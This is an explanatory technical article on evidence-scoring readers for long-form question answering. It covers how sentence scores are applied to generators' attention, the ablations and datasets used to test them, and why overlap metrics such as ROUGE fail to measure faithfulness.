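# Evidence-scoring readers for text generators: how sentence scores are meant to make answers more faithful, and what ablations show

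## What an evidence-scoring reader is and what it is meant to fix

An evidence-scoring reader is a component of a question-answering system that gives each sentence in a set of documents a probability of being evidence for the answer to a question. Another model, the generator, then writes the answer from the question and the documents, with the scores as guidance. Designers have applied the scores by changing the generator's internal weights (weighting), removing low-scoring sentences (deleting) and tagging high-scoring ones in the prompt (marking). Salience guidance is the general name for using the scores to push the generator to rely on some sentences more than on others.

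The idea belongs to long-form question answering, the task of writing a paragraph in reply to an open question. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large dataset for the task, about 270,000 questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". In one example, a user asks how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems and gets a 327-word reply. "Why" and "how" questions dominate, so a system cannot answer just by copying out a name or a date.

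In most systems, a retriever searches a large collection, such as Wikipedia or a crawl of the web, for documents likely to bear on the question, and a generator writes the answer. Nothing forces the answer to stick to the documents. The generator can fill gaps with what it learned from other text, confuse two facts that appear close together, or make something up. Such unsupported statements are usually called hallucinations, and evidence-scoring readers are an attempt to reduce them. *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the best-known design, RBG, describes the sentence scores as "an emphasis on answer-related facts".

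In a fictional example of such scoring, someone asks when a bridge opened. The retriever returns two documents with four sentences in total, and the reader scores each sentence.

| Document | Sentence | Evidence probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Engineers designed the bridge in 1923 | 0.15 |
| A | The bridge opened in 1932 | 0.70 |
| A | Crowds lined the road | 0.10 |
| B | The toll ended in 1950 | 0.05 |

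The probabilities add up to one across both documents, so one sentence's probability can rise only if others fall. Document A also contains a wrong year, 1923, that looks much like the right answer and appears in a sentence about the same bridge.

### How the generator and the reader work

The generators in the early work have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each input word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The decoder writes the answer one word at a time, using cross-attention to draw on the encoder's vectors before each new word. In the Transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, the decoder supplies a "query" vector and the encoder supplies a "key" and a "value" vector for every input word. The model compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average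 of the values. After writing "The bridge opened in", a well-trained decoder should put much of its weight on "1932" in the input. Decoder-only models, such as the GPT family, have no separate encoder. They process the documents, question and answer as one sequence, and use attention within that sequence to draw on the documents and question.

Long inputs require a lot of computation because every word in the encoder attends to every other word, so the work grows with the square of the length. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, avoided most of this work with a design called Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). Its encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question, and its decoder then attends to the vectors of all passages at once. With 100 passages of 250 word pieces each, the encoder compares 6.25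 million pairs of word pieces per layer, instead of the 625 million that a single long input would require. Going from 10 passages to 100 improved accuracy by 3.5% on one set of short-answer questions and by 6% on another. In the bridge case, FiD would encode the toll sentence separately from the other three, and only the decoder would attend to all four. An evidence-scoring reader adds an explicit score for which sentence holds the answer, which FiD does not produce.

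The technique behind many readers comes from extractive question answering, where a model points to the answer in a passage and writes nothing. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, each with a stretch of the paragraph as its answer. *BERT* (2018) sets out what became a standard method for such data. The model reads question and passage as one sequence and produces a vector T_i for each word i. Training adds a vector S for "start" and a vector E for "end". The probability that the answer starts at word i is

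P_i = exp(S·T_i) / Σ_j exp(S·T_j)

where S·T_i is the dot product of the two vectors and the sum runs over all words j in the passage. The same formula with E in place of S gives the probability that the answer ends there. To answer, the model picks the span from word i to word j, with j no earlier than i, for which S·T_i + E·T_j is largest. For the bridge question both distributions should peak on "1932". An evidence-scoring reader of this type stops before the final choice: it pools the word probabilities into a score for each sentence and normalises the scores over all the retrieved documents.

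The term "reader" is used in different ways. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), for example, calls FiD itself a "generative reader", whereas an evidence-scoring reader only scores text.

### Faithfulness, factual correctness and relevance

An answer is faithful if the documents given to the generator support its statements. It is factually correct if its statements are true, whatever their source. It is relevant if it addresses the question.

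An answer can have some of these properties without being relevant, faithful and true all at once. Suppose document A is wrong about the year, and the bridge actually opened in 1933. "The bridge opened in 1932" is then relevant and faithful, but false. "The bridge opened in 1933" is relevant and true, but unfaithful, because the generator cannot have got that year from its documents. "The toll ended in 1950" is faithful and may well be true, but it is irrelevant because the question was not about the toll.

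Real systems produce all of these mismatches. *Generative Long-form Question Answering* (Su, 2022) shows a system that was asked what "ABC" stands for in the name of a liquor store and described liquor stores at some length without explaining the letters. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a true but unsupported statement. A model summarising a news article on the London mayoral election added the year, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they make a better summary, and they note that the field has no consensus on this. For someone who wants to check an answer against its sources, an unsupported statement is a problem even when it is true.

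The distinction matters more when unsupported statements are often true. In the same study, trained annotators found hallucinated content in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Over 90% of the additions from outside the articles were wrong, so making those systems' summaries more faithful would mostly have made them more accurate too. The link between faithfulness and accuracy probably weakens as generators learn more about the world, since the pretrained models in the study already had the highest share of true additions.

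Some evaluations merge correctness and faithfulness. Su and colleagues asked human raters to judge "factual correctness", which they defined as covering both qualities for the facts in an answer. The raters checked statements against Wikipedia, other web pages and the reference answer. A true statement with no basis in the retrieved documents could pass, so a higher rating does not show that the generator followed its documents more closely.

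### What the overlap scores measure

Human judgement is slow and costly, so most experiments rely on automatic comparison with a reference answer, usually one that a person wrote. The strictest measure is exact match (EM), the percentage of answers identical to an accepted answer after punctuation and articles are removed. F1 is more lenient. It treats both answers as bags of words and takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the generated words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the generated answer). When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored people's answers against other people's, the answers got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match gives no credit for a correct answer in different words, which makes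 it useless for whole paragraphs, while F1 ignores word order.

ROUGE-L, the usual score for long answers, does take order into account. Lin, in *ROUGE*, bases it on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an answer of n words,

R = LCS / m,  P = LCS / n,  F = (1 + β²)·R·P / (R + β²·P)

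where β sets the weight of recall R against precision P, and β = 1 treats them equally. Lin gives an example that also exposes the limits of the method. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentence "the gunman kill police" still scores 0.5, although the killer and the victim have changed places.

The bridge shows how far overlap can mislead. Take "The bridge opened in 1932" as the reference, and assume that it is true.

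| Generated answer | EM | F1 | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1923 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| It was in 1932 that traffic first crossed | 0 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The wrong answer scores much higher than the right one on both graded measures, because a single wrong word lowers the score only slightly, while different wording lowers it a lot.

A more basic limitation is that all three scores compare the answer with the reference and not with the retrieved documents, so they measure faithfulness only indirectly. They can even reward unfaithful answers. In the mayoral example, the journalist's own summary also contained "2016", so a system that added the unsupported year gained overlap. Maynez and colleagues found that automatic tests of whether the source text entails the summary tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than ROUGE did. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating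 Text Summarization* (2026) still cites their work as a reason to measure a text against its source. The problem is worse for long answers, because a good paragraph can take many forms. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) obtained a competitive ROUGE-L on ELI5 by copying the question five times.

### Four assumptions behind the design

The argument that sentence scores make answers more faithful is a chain of four assumptions:

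1. The evidence is in the retrieved text.
2. The reader can find it.
3. The generator would otherwise miss it.
4. Emphasis changes what the generator writes.

Each can fail while the others hold. Researchers can test them with ablations, experiments that remove or alter one component of a system and measure what changes.

**Presence of the evidence.** Fan and colleagues built a support document for each ELI5 question from passages in 100 web pages, then checked a sample of 500 questions by hand. The document held the complete answer in 65% of cases and some relevant information in 92%, so in roughly a third of cases even a perfect reader could point to at most part of an answer. Normalised scores hide missing evidence. If the retriever had missed the sentence about the bridge's opening and the other three scores kept their proportions, the design sentence would rise from 0.15 to 0.50, and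 the reader would point to the wrong year. *BERT* handles unanswerable questions by adding a "no answer" option that competes with the real spans, but a probability distribution over sentences alone has no such option.

Finding the right sentence is easier than finding the exact words, which favours scoring by sentence. An early, simple model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested chose the correct sentence 79.3% of the time, though its F1 on exact answers was only 51.0%. An ensemble of BERT models later raised F1 on the same dataset to 93.2%. But each of those questions has its answer in one place, whereas in ELI5 no single sentence contains the full answer. ELI5 also doesn't mark which sentences are evidence, so Fan and colleagues had to train their extractive model on a substitute target, the run of up to five sentences with the highest ROUGE score against the reference answer. A model trained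 this way learns which sentences resemble an answer, but a sentence can resemble an answer without supporting it. The model's selections scored 17.5 on ROUGE-L, against 17.0 for plain word matching with the question.

A generator may not need a separate reader to find evidence, because cross-attention already helps it find the useful parts of the input. *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (2020) trains a retriever to imitate FiD's attention scores, on the assumption that they are a good proxy for how useful a passage is. If that is right, a separate reader may largely duplicate the generator's work, at least for whole passages. One result from Fan and colleagues suggests that the generator does need help. Their basic generator scored 22.8 on ROUGE-L with the support documents and 22.7 without them, perhaps because it overlooked the evidence. It is equally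 possible that it didn't need the evidence, or that ROUGE-L was too coarse to show a difference.

Emphasizing a sentence has no effect on a generator that ignores its documents, and Krishna and colleagues found that swapping in random documents barely changed their system's answers. A generator that does use its documents can still misread the emphasized sentence. A score of 0.70 on "The bridge opened in 1932" makes the generator more likely to write about the opening and less likely to write about the toll. But it may still attach the year 1923 from the neighboring sentence, in which case the scores have made the answer more relevant without making it faithful.

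## 2017 to 2021: relevance scores inside the attention of summarisers

The practice of putting relevance scores into a generator's attention developed in summarisation, where a model writes a short version of one or more documents. In query-focused summarisation, the model is also given a question or topic that the summary must address, so the task closely resembles long-form question answering. Much of the early work modified one network, the pointer-generator.

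### The pointer-generator

Most neural summarisers before 2017 chose every word from a fixed vocabulary, so they could not produce a name outside it. They also often replaced a rare word with a common one. One such model summarised an article in which Nigeria's new government was confident it could thwart criminals, and wrote that the government was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives this example and proposes a network that can also copy words from the article.

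Before each output word t, the decoder gives every input word i a raw attention score

e_i^t = v·tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s_t + b)

where h_i is the encoder's vector for word i, s_t is the current state of the decoder, and training sets v, W_h, W_s and b. A softmax, the same exponentiate-and-normalise step as in the BERT formula, turns the raw scores into attention weights a_i^t that add up to one. The network then averages the encoder's vectors with these weights and uses the average for two things. It computes P_vocab, a distribution over 50,000 vocabulary words, and a switch p_gen between 0 and 1. The probability that the next word is w is

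P(w) = p_gen·P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen)·Σ a_i^t

where the sum runs over every position i at which w occurs in the input. This sum is the copy distribution. See and colleagues simply reuse the attention for it, so it changes with every word the decoder writes, whereas RBG's copy distribution stays fixed for the whole answer.

Suppose the decoder has written "The bridge opened in", with p_gen at 0.2, attention of 0.6 on "1932" and 0.2 on "1923", and a vocabulary probability of 0.05 for each year. Then "1932" gets a final probability of 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.49, and "1923" gets 0.17. At the previous step, when the next word was "in", most of the attention would have been on other words.

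On CNN/Daily Mail, a dataset of about 300,000 news articles with short summaries, copying raised ROUGE-L from 28.83 to 33.42. Adding coverage, a mechanism that discourages the decoder from attending to the same words repeatedly, raised it to 36.38. Using the article's first three sentences as the summary scored 36.57. The network relied heavily on copying, with p_gen averaging 0.17 at test time. The final model copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries.

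See and colleagues also concluded, though only from reading examples, that the network almost always copied factual details correctly. Later counts partly support this. For *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had annotators check several systems' summaries of 250 CNN/Daily Mail articles, and found factual errors in 26% of the pointer-generator's summaries and 74% of those from a plain sequence-to-sequence model. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries that demand much more rewriting, the pointer-generator's error rate was above 96%. Copying seems to help mainly where a summary can stay close to the wording of its source.

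A summariser can copy every word from an article and still get the fact wrong. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) quotes a pointer-generator summary in which "prince george is due to give birth to her second child". All of these words appear in one sentence of the article, which says that George will soon be an older brother because the duchess is due to give birth. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) traces the inaccuracies of pointer-generator networks to attention that jumps wrongly between parts of the article. A score for the whole sentence could not have prevented the error about Prince George, because the right and wrong subjects are both in that sentence.

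### Restricting what the model may copy

Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018), in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, wanted the pointer-generator to choose its content better and copy fewer long runs of text. They trained a separate tagger, the content selector, to predict which words of an article would appear in its summary. At test time they set the copy probability to zero for every word the selector scored below a threshold, and renormalised the rest. The encoder still read the full article, and the decoder could still write a blocked word from its vocabulary. ROUGE-L rose from 36.12 to 38.34. A softer version, which multiplied the copy attention by the selector's probabilities during both training and testing, reached only 35.81.

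The gain in overlap came with more errors. Falke and colleagues had crowd workers check 100 summaries from each system against the articles. *SummEval* (2020) reports expert ratings of "consistency", or factual agreement with the source.

| Study | Measure | Pointer-generator | With content selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falke and colleagues | Incorrect summaries | 8% | 25% |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Summaries with factual errors | 26% | 62% |
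| *SummEval* | Consistency rating (higher is better) | 4.65 | 4.25 |

A likely reason is that the selector breaks up long copied runs, so the decoder has to join more fragments. Falke and colleagues observed that the system often combined a subject and an object from different parts of a complex sentence. An article on England's right-back, who was about to leave Liverpool, became a summary in which "england's premier league clubs" were set to leave Liverpool. The comparisons are not ablations, since the two systems also differ in how they penalise short or repetitive output. Still, three independent evaluations rank the two systems in the same order, which is the reverse of their order by ROUGE.

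### Multiplying raw attention by relevance

Gehrmann's selector picks content for a general summary, without regard to a question. Baumel, Eyal and Elhadad (2018) added a query in *Query Focused Abstractive Summarization*. They used data from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) of 2005 to 2007, where each task pairs a query with a set of news documents and human summaries of about 250 words. Each year has only about 50 tasks, far too few to train a summariser, so they took a trained pointer-generator and changed its attention as it generated the summary, without retraining any part of it.

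Their method starts by scoring each sentence for relevance to the query, and every word in the sentence inherits the score. At each output step, the network multiplies each word's raw attention score by its relevance before the softmax:

ê_i^t = Rel_i × e_i^t

The new attention feeds both the vocabulary distribution and the copy distribution, so relevance affects both the words the network generates and the words it copies. Baumel and colleagues tried three simple relevance models. One counts the words that the query and the sentence share. The other two represent the query and the sentence as vectors and compute their cosine similarity, using either TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight, or word2vec, a set of vectors trained to place similar words close together. They multiplied the cosine scores by ten to make them range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1.

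The obvious alternative to weighting was to filter the input, so they used this as a baseline. They kept the half of the sentences that shared the most words with the query, in their original order, and passed them to the unmodified network. They expected it to do badly because a filtered article no longer resembles the coherent text the network was trained on. With weighting, the encoder still reads the full document and only the decoder's attention changes. The table shows ROUGE-L when each system summarised the longest document in a set.

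| Method | DUC 2005 | DUC 2006 | DUC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network, no query | 11.28 | 13.35 | 14.04 |
| Filtered input (shared words) | 11.20 | 13.48 | 14.76 |
| Weighted attention (shared words) | 11.79 | 14.69 | 16.38 |
| Weighted attention (word2vec) | 11.52 | 14.46 | 15.90 |
| Weighted attention (TF-IDF) | 11.00 | 12.90 | 13.50 |

The ROUGE scores are low throughout because a short summary of one document can't match a 250-word reference that covers the whole set. Filtering barely improved on ignoring the query. Weighting with the same shared-word scores beat filtering by 0.6 to 1.6 points, and nearly all of these differences, including those on two other ROUGE measures, were statistically significant. But the mechanism passes bad scores to the generator as readily as good ones, and the TF-IDF scores made the output worse than ignoring the query in every year. Baumel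 and colleagues suspect that their ROUGE settings are to blame, since these counted frequent words, which TF-IDF plays down.

To find out how much a better relevance model could add, they built an "oracle" that scores sentences by their similarity to the human summaries instead of the query. In this test, the system worked through the documents one at a time until its summary reached 250 words. The comparison system, the Cross Entropy Summarizer, extracts whole sentences and was the best on this data at the time. Each table cell gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which measure the overlap of single words and of adjacent word pairs.

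| Method | DUC 2005 | DUC 2006 | DUC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross Entropy Summarizer | 40.33 / 7.94 | 43.00 / 9.69 | 45.43 / 12.02 |
| Weighted attention (shared words) | 39.82 / 6.98 | 42.89 / 8.73 | 43.92 / 10.13 |
| Weighted attention (oracle) | 43.48 / 8.75 | 46.64 / 10.96 | 47.91 / 12.77 |

With oracle scores, weighting raised ROUGE-1 by about four points, and the system scored higher than the extractive one. Some of that gain is circular, because the oracle selects sentences that resemble the reference summaries and ROUGE measures resemblance to those same summaries. The result still shows that weighting changes what the network writes, which is one of the assumptions behind evidence-scoring readers.

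The evaluation by Baumel and colleagues provides little evidence about faithfulness. They measured ROUGE and read some of the output, which they found as readable as before, though the weighting disturbed the coverage mechanism and some sentences appeared twice. About a third of the sentences in the longer summaries were copied verbatim. They did not check whether the documents supported the other sentences.

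### What the multiplication does

Multiplying a raw score is different from multiplying attention, and the difference has two odd consequences.

A word with zero relevance gets a raw score of 0. The softmax exponentiates that to 1, so the word keeps some attention, and may get most of it if the other raw scores are negative. The formula for e_i^t also allows a word's raw score to be negative before it is multiplied by relevance. High relevance then lowers the word's attention, because multiplying −0.5 by a relevance of 7 gives −3.5.

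Take the three years in the bridge documents, and suppose that their sentences have relevance scores of 7, 1.5 and 0 after scaling. If the three words have equal raw scores, each gets a third of the attention in the unmodified network, whatever the common value. After multiplication the value matters a great deal:

| Word | Relevance | Attention if raw scores are 0.5 | Attention if raw scores are −0.5 |
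|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 7 | 91% | 2% |
| 1923 | 1.5 | 6% | 31% |
| 1950 | 0 | 3% | 67% |

Nothing in training keeps the original network's raw scores above zero, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Once the scores are multiplied, however, it matters whether they are above or below zero. ROUGE went up with two of the three relevance models, so the reversal in the last column is probably not the usual case, but nothing in the method prevents it.

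The scale of the relevance scores matters for the same reason. Two words with raw scores of 3 and 1 split the attention 88 to 12. If both have a relevance of 0.3, the raw scores shrink to 0.9 and 0.3, and the split becomes 65 to 35. If both have a relevance of 3, the split is more than 99 to 1. Relevance scores therefore even out or sharpen the attention even when they are equal and give no reason to prefer either word. Cosine scores between 0 and 1 would nearly always even it out, so Baumel and colleagues multiplied them by ten, which they report had a significant effect on ROUGE.

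Multiplying after the softmax avoids all of these problems. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Model for Extractive and Abstractive Summarization using Inconsistency Loss*, did this with a pointer-generator for general news summaries. A second network gives each sentence a probability β of belonging in the summary, and the new attention for word i in sentence n is

â_i^t = a_i^t × β_n / Σ_j (a_j^t × β_n(j))

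where n(j) is the sentence that contains word j. A probability of zero now means no attention, and the sign of the raw score no longer matters. With β at 0.70, 0.15 and 0 for the three sentences about the bridge, three equally attended years would end up at 82%, 18% and 0%. Mathematically, this is the same as adding the logarithm of β to the raw score before the softmax. *Multi-stage Pretraining for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) describes a cruder form of the same operation, which excludes a word from copying by subtracting 10,000 from its raw score.

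Hsu and colleagues also compared weighting with deletion. When the summariser saw only sentences with a probability above 0.5, ROUGE-L was 36.34, about the same as the ordinary pointer-generator's 36.38. Weighting gave 36.68, or 37.13 with an extra training penalty for attending to words in low-scoring sentences. The gain from weighting alone is small given the margin of error of up to 0.24 on each score, and the weighting and deletion versions also differed in training and input length. The evidence for weighting over deletion was therefore weak, and later methods, from 2023 on, went back to deleting sentences. Human raters preferred the weighted model's summaries to the pointer-generator's for informativeness (3.58 against 3.18 out of 5) and readability (3.70 against 3.47), but they did not rate faithfulness.

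### Adding answer probabilities: QFS-BART

A sentence can share words with a question without answering it. In *Improve Query Focused Abstractive Summarization by Incorporating Answer Relevance*, Su, Yu and Fung (2021) therefore replaced relevance to the query with relevance to the answer, as scored by a question-answering model. Su led the work on RBG a year later.

Their system, QFS-BART, uses a model trained on six question-answering datasets, among them SQuAD. Like BERT, the model gives each word in the document a start and an end probability, and the sum of the two is the word's answer relevance:

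r_i = P_start(i) + P_end(i)

The generator is BART, a pretrained Transformer with an encoder and a decoder. It has no copy distribution, so the scores can affect the output only through cross-attention. In every decoder layer, QFS-BART adds r_i to the raw attention score of word i before the softmax, and r_i is the same for every output word. The input also includes the question, whose words all receive the highest score found in the document.

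Addition behaves better than Baumel's multiplication because a relevance score of zero leaves a word's raw attention score unchanged, and a positive one raises the word's attention relative to unscored words even if its raw score is negative. The effect is also easy to calculate, since adding r to a raw score multiplies the word's attention odds by exp(r). If two words have equal attention and one gets a relevance score of 0.9, the odds become exp(0.9) ≈ 2.46 to 1, or about 71% and 29% of their combined attention.

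Since r is always below 2, the factor is always below exp(2) ≈ 7.4, so a word with 1% of the attention in some layer can rise to about 7% at most, and only if the other words have scores of zero. A strong preference in the generator's own attention can therefore override the scores. Fine-tuning may loosen this limit, because BART continues to train with the scores in place and can learn to rely on them more, though it can also learn to offset them.

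The scores are also uneven within an answer. Start probabilities add up to one over the document, and so do end probabilities, so the word scores total two. If the question-answering model were certain that the answer is the span "The bridge opened in 1932", then "The" and "1932" would each score 1 and the three words between them would score 0. An evidence-scoring reader avoids this by pooling the probabilities by sentence, but it then can't favour one word over another in the same sentence.

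### The evidence for QFS-BART

The main test was on Debatepedia, a dataset of short passages from an online encyclopedia of debates, each with a query and a one-sentence summary. *Diversity driven Attention Model for Query-based Abstractive Summarization* (2017) introduced it with 12,695 examples.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BART | 57.98 | 43.62 | 56.30 |
| QFS-BART | 59.02 | 44.59 | 57.44 |

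The gain is about one point on each measure, and it may not come from the answer scores alone. QFS-BART was trained on XSum before Debatepedia, while Su, Yu and Fung describe the plain BART baseline as trained directly on Debatepedia. A clean ablation would have trained both systems the same way. Their results table also lists Baumel's method at 53.09, 16.10 and 46.18, but those are recall scores and can't be compared with the F-scores around them. Baumel and colleagues obtained them with summaries ten times longer than required.

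Debatepedia is a poor test of whether a system uses the query. *Domain Adaptation with Pre-trained Transformers for Query Focused Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) reports that ROUGE-L fell by only one point, from 57.05 to 56.07, when a comparable summariser no longer received the query. The drop was not statistically significant. On MS MARCO, a dataset of real search questions, the same change lowered the score by 17 points. In a manual check of 100 Debatepedia examples, 52% of the queries had nothing to do with the passage or the summary. A question-answering model has no answer to find in such cases, so its scores are noise.

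Worse, many of the test summaries were already in the training data. *Few-shot Query-Focused Summarization with Prefix-Merging* (2022) puts the share at around 64%, counting exact copies and near-copies that differ by less than two words. On the paper's new split, which keeps similar examples together, BART's ROUGE-L dropped from 57.03 to 22.95. Most of both systems' overlap in the original test was probably memorised, so a one-point difference between them is weak evidence.

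Su, Yu and Fung tested QFS-BART on DUC data in an appendix, with mixed results. Its ROUGE-1 score was higher than plain BART's on the 2006 data (39.4 against 38.9) but lower on the 2007 data (39.2 against 40.4). Joining the sentences that the question-answering model ranked highest scored 39.1 and 40.6, so on this data the generator added little to the reader's selection. They suspect that the 300 or so training examples were too few.

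These figures are all ROUGE scores, which don't measure faithfulness, and the only look at content is a single worked example. In it, a former interrogator writes that a detainee gave useful intelligence under traditional questioning, before any harsh techniques, and the query asks whether traditional methods are insufficient. Plain BART wrote that "Al Qaeda detainee Abu Zubaydah has been cooperative under traditional interrogation". QFS-BART wrote that "The same info can be obtained by traditional interrogation", which matches the reference almost word for word. The second summary is more relevant because it answers the query more directly. The passage broadly supports both summaries, except that it never mentions Al Qaeda, which plain BART's summary does. Because many test summaries also appear in the training data, QFS-BART may have reproduced its sentence from there instead of deriving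 it from the passage.

*GSum* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported that a summariser could produce more faithful summaries when given guidance, such as a set of highlighted sentences, as an additional input. The model receives this guidance as input rather than using it to scale or add to its attention, so the finding supports pointing a generator to important sentences but does not show whether weighting its attention is a good way to do it.

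## 2021: evidence that generators ignored their documents, and training against it

A summariser has to use its input because the facts it must report are in the article, but a question-answering system can ignore the retrieved documents and write from what it learned in training. Krishna and colleagues found that their own system did this while it led the public ELI5 leaderboard.

The leaderboard is part of KILT, a benchmark of tasks that require looking things up in Wikipedia. Its combined score for ELI5 is the answer's ROUGE-L, set to zero unless annotators marked the top-ranked document as supporting a reference answer. The system scored 2.4, compared with 1.9 for the best earlier entry. Its retriever supplies seven Wikipedia paragraphs. Its generator, a decoder-only model with 486 million parameters, was first trained on about 28,000 books published before 1919, then on 272,634 ELI5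 questions with their retrieved paragraphs.

### Replacing the retrieved documents with random ones

Krishna and colleagues replaced the seven retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia at test time, without changing the trained system. If the answers depended on the retrieved paragraphs, they should have become much worse. The overlap rows in the table compare every answer with the retrieved paragraphs, even when the generator received random ones.

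| Measure | Given retrieved paragraphs | Given random paragraphs | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L against the reference answers | 24.42 | 24.20 | – |
| Words also in the retrieved paragraphs | 52.3% | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| Word pairs also in the retrieved paragraphs | 9.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Nouns, names and numbers in the retrieved paragraphs but not in the question | 34.4% | 31.7% | 28.8% |

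The last row is the most informative because it excludes common function words and anything the generator could copy from the question. The generator matched 31.7% of the remaining words without receiving the paragraphs, presumably because two texts on one topic share much of their vocabulary. Giving it the paragraphs raised that figure by less than three points.

Poor retrieval does not explain the result. In the roughly 23% of cases where the retriever had found an annotated document, ROUGE-L was 23.74 with the retrieved paragraphs and 23.91 with random ones.

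Human judges showed no clear preference either. Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers a question with both answers in random order and asked which answered it better. Across two sampling settings, one for safer and one for more varied text, 130 ratings favoured the answers generated with retrieved paragraphs, 127 favoured those generated with random ones, and 105 were ties. On factual correctness, ratings at the safer setting favoured the retrieved paragraphs 10 to 2, with 9 ties. This is the only hint that the documents helped, but it rests on 21 ratings, and ratings at the other setting favoured the random paragraphs 29 to 23.

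Other systems on the leaderboard showed a similar pattern. BART without retrieval scored 20.6 on ROUGE-L, while two systems that added a retriever to BART scored 17.4 and 14.1.

### Why the documents made so little difference

Krishna and colleagues offer two explanations, both about the training data. Reddit users did not write their answers from the Wikipedia paragraphs the retriever later found. The human answers share 28.8% of their content words with those paragraphs and 15.1% with random ones, so a generator trained to imitate the answers benefits little from using the documents.

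The other explanation is that the generator's training data already contained versions of most of the test questions. For 300 validation questions, Krishna and colleagues retrieved the seven most similar training questions and had three crowd workers judge each pair. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and all had a training question on a similar topic. Fan and colleagues had tried to remove duplicates when they built ELI5, but they compared questions by TF-IDF, which misses paraphrases that use different words.

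The exact figure is uncertain because agreement among the workers was only fair (0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and an automatic paraphrase detector flagged 43.6% of the questions. In *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021) confirmed the overlap by comparing sentence vectors, but found less of it. They also describe a revised version of ELI5 without most of the paraphrases.

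The evidence that memorised answers caused the problem is weaker than the evidence for the overlap. If the generator was mostly recalling training answers, it should have done much better on questions with a paraphrase in the training set. By the automatic detector's split, it scored 24.6 on ROUGE-L for those questions and 24.2 for the rest. By the crowd workers' split, it scored 24.3 for questions with a paraphrase and 24.8 for the rest, though the latter group had only 53 questions. Either memorisation contributed little to the problem or ROUGE-L could not detect it.

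### Why the usual evaluations missed the problem

Krishna and colleagues tested ROUGE-L by scoring texts that were clearly not good answers and comparing those scores with the scores of real systems and human answers on the validation set.

| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, a system that adds a retriever to BART | 16.1 |
| A random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| BART with a different retriever | 18.5 |
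| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the others | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

The system scored higher than people on this measure. Yet when volunteers compared its answers with the longest human answers, they preferred the human ones 68% of the time and the system's 14%. Length accounts for part of the system's score. Its answers averaged 187 word pieces, and cutting them to about the first 18 lowered ROUGE-L from 24.4 to 17.4.

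Human evaluation also had problems. Most of the 20 volunteers were computer science students, who often did not know enough about the history or biology in an answer to say whether it was right. They needed about two minutes per pair and found it especially hard to judge answers that were partly correct but then repeated or contradicted themselves.

Hiring experts to judge answers helps only to a degree. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and still often disagreed about which answer was better. They also checked automatic scores against earlier human judgements. When Krishna and colleagues' data compared human answers with system answers, ROUGE matched the human preference 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. On a different set of judgements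 about factual accuracy, ROUGE was right 46% of the time, and QAFactEval, which compares an answer with the evidence documents, was right 69% of the time. *LFQA-E* (2024) notes that ROUGE nevertheless stayed in wide use for long answers.

A rise in ROUGE-L cannot show that a generator used its documents, because this system set a record without using them. Adding evidence scores to the sentences may not make such a generator rely on its documents. Shifting cross-attention from one sentence to another changes little if the decoder takes its content from memory. A copy distribution is harder to ignore, but training also sets how much the generator copies instead of drawing from its vocabulary, and it does little to encourage copying when the generator can predict the answers without its documents.

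Random documents are therefore a useful control, which Su and colleagues later applied to RBG. Testing a reader's scores requires a narrower control that keeps the documents and randomises only what the reader selects or emphasises. *EpiLens* (2026), a system that classifies epidemiology papers, includes a baseline of this kind, in which the model receives random passages from the same paper instead of the ones judged relevant.

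### Later generators

The 2021 result does not hold for generators in general. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on 271 ELI5 questions with GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, neither fine-tuned on ELI5. The relevant documents came from WebGPT, an OpenAI model trained to search the web and write answers from what it finds. An entailment model estimated how many answer sentences those documents supported.

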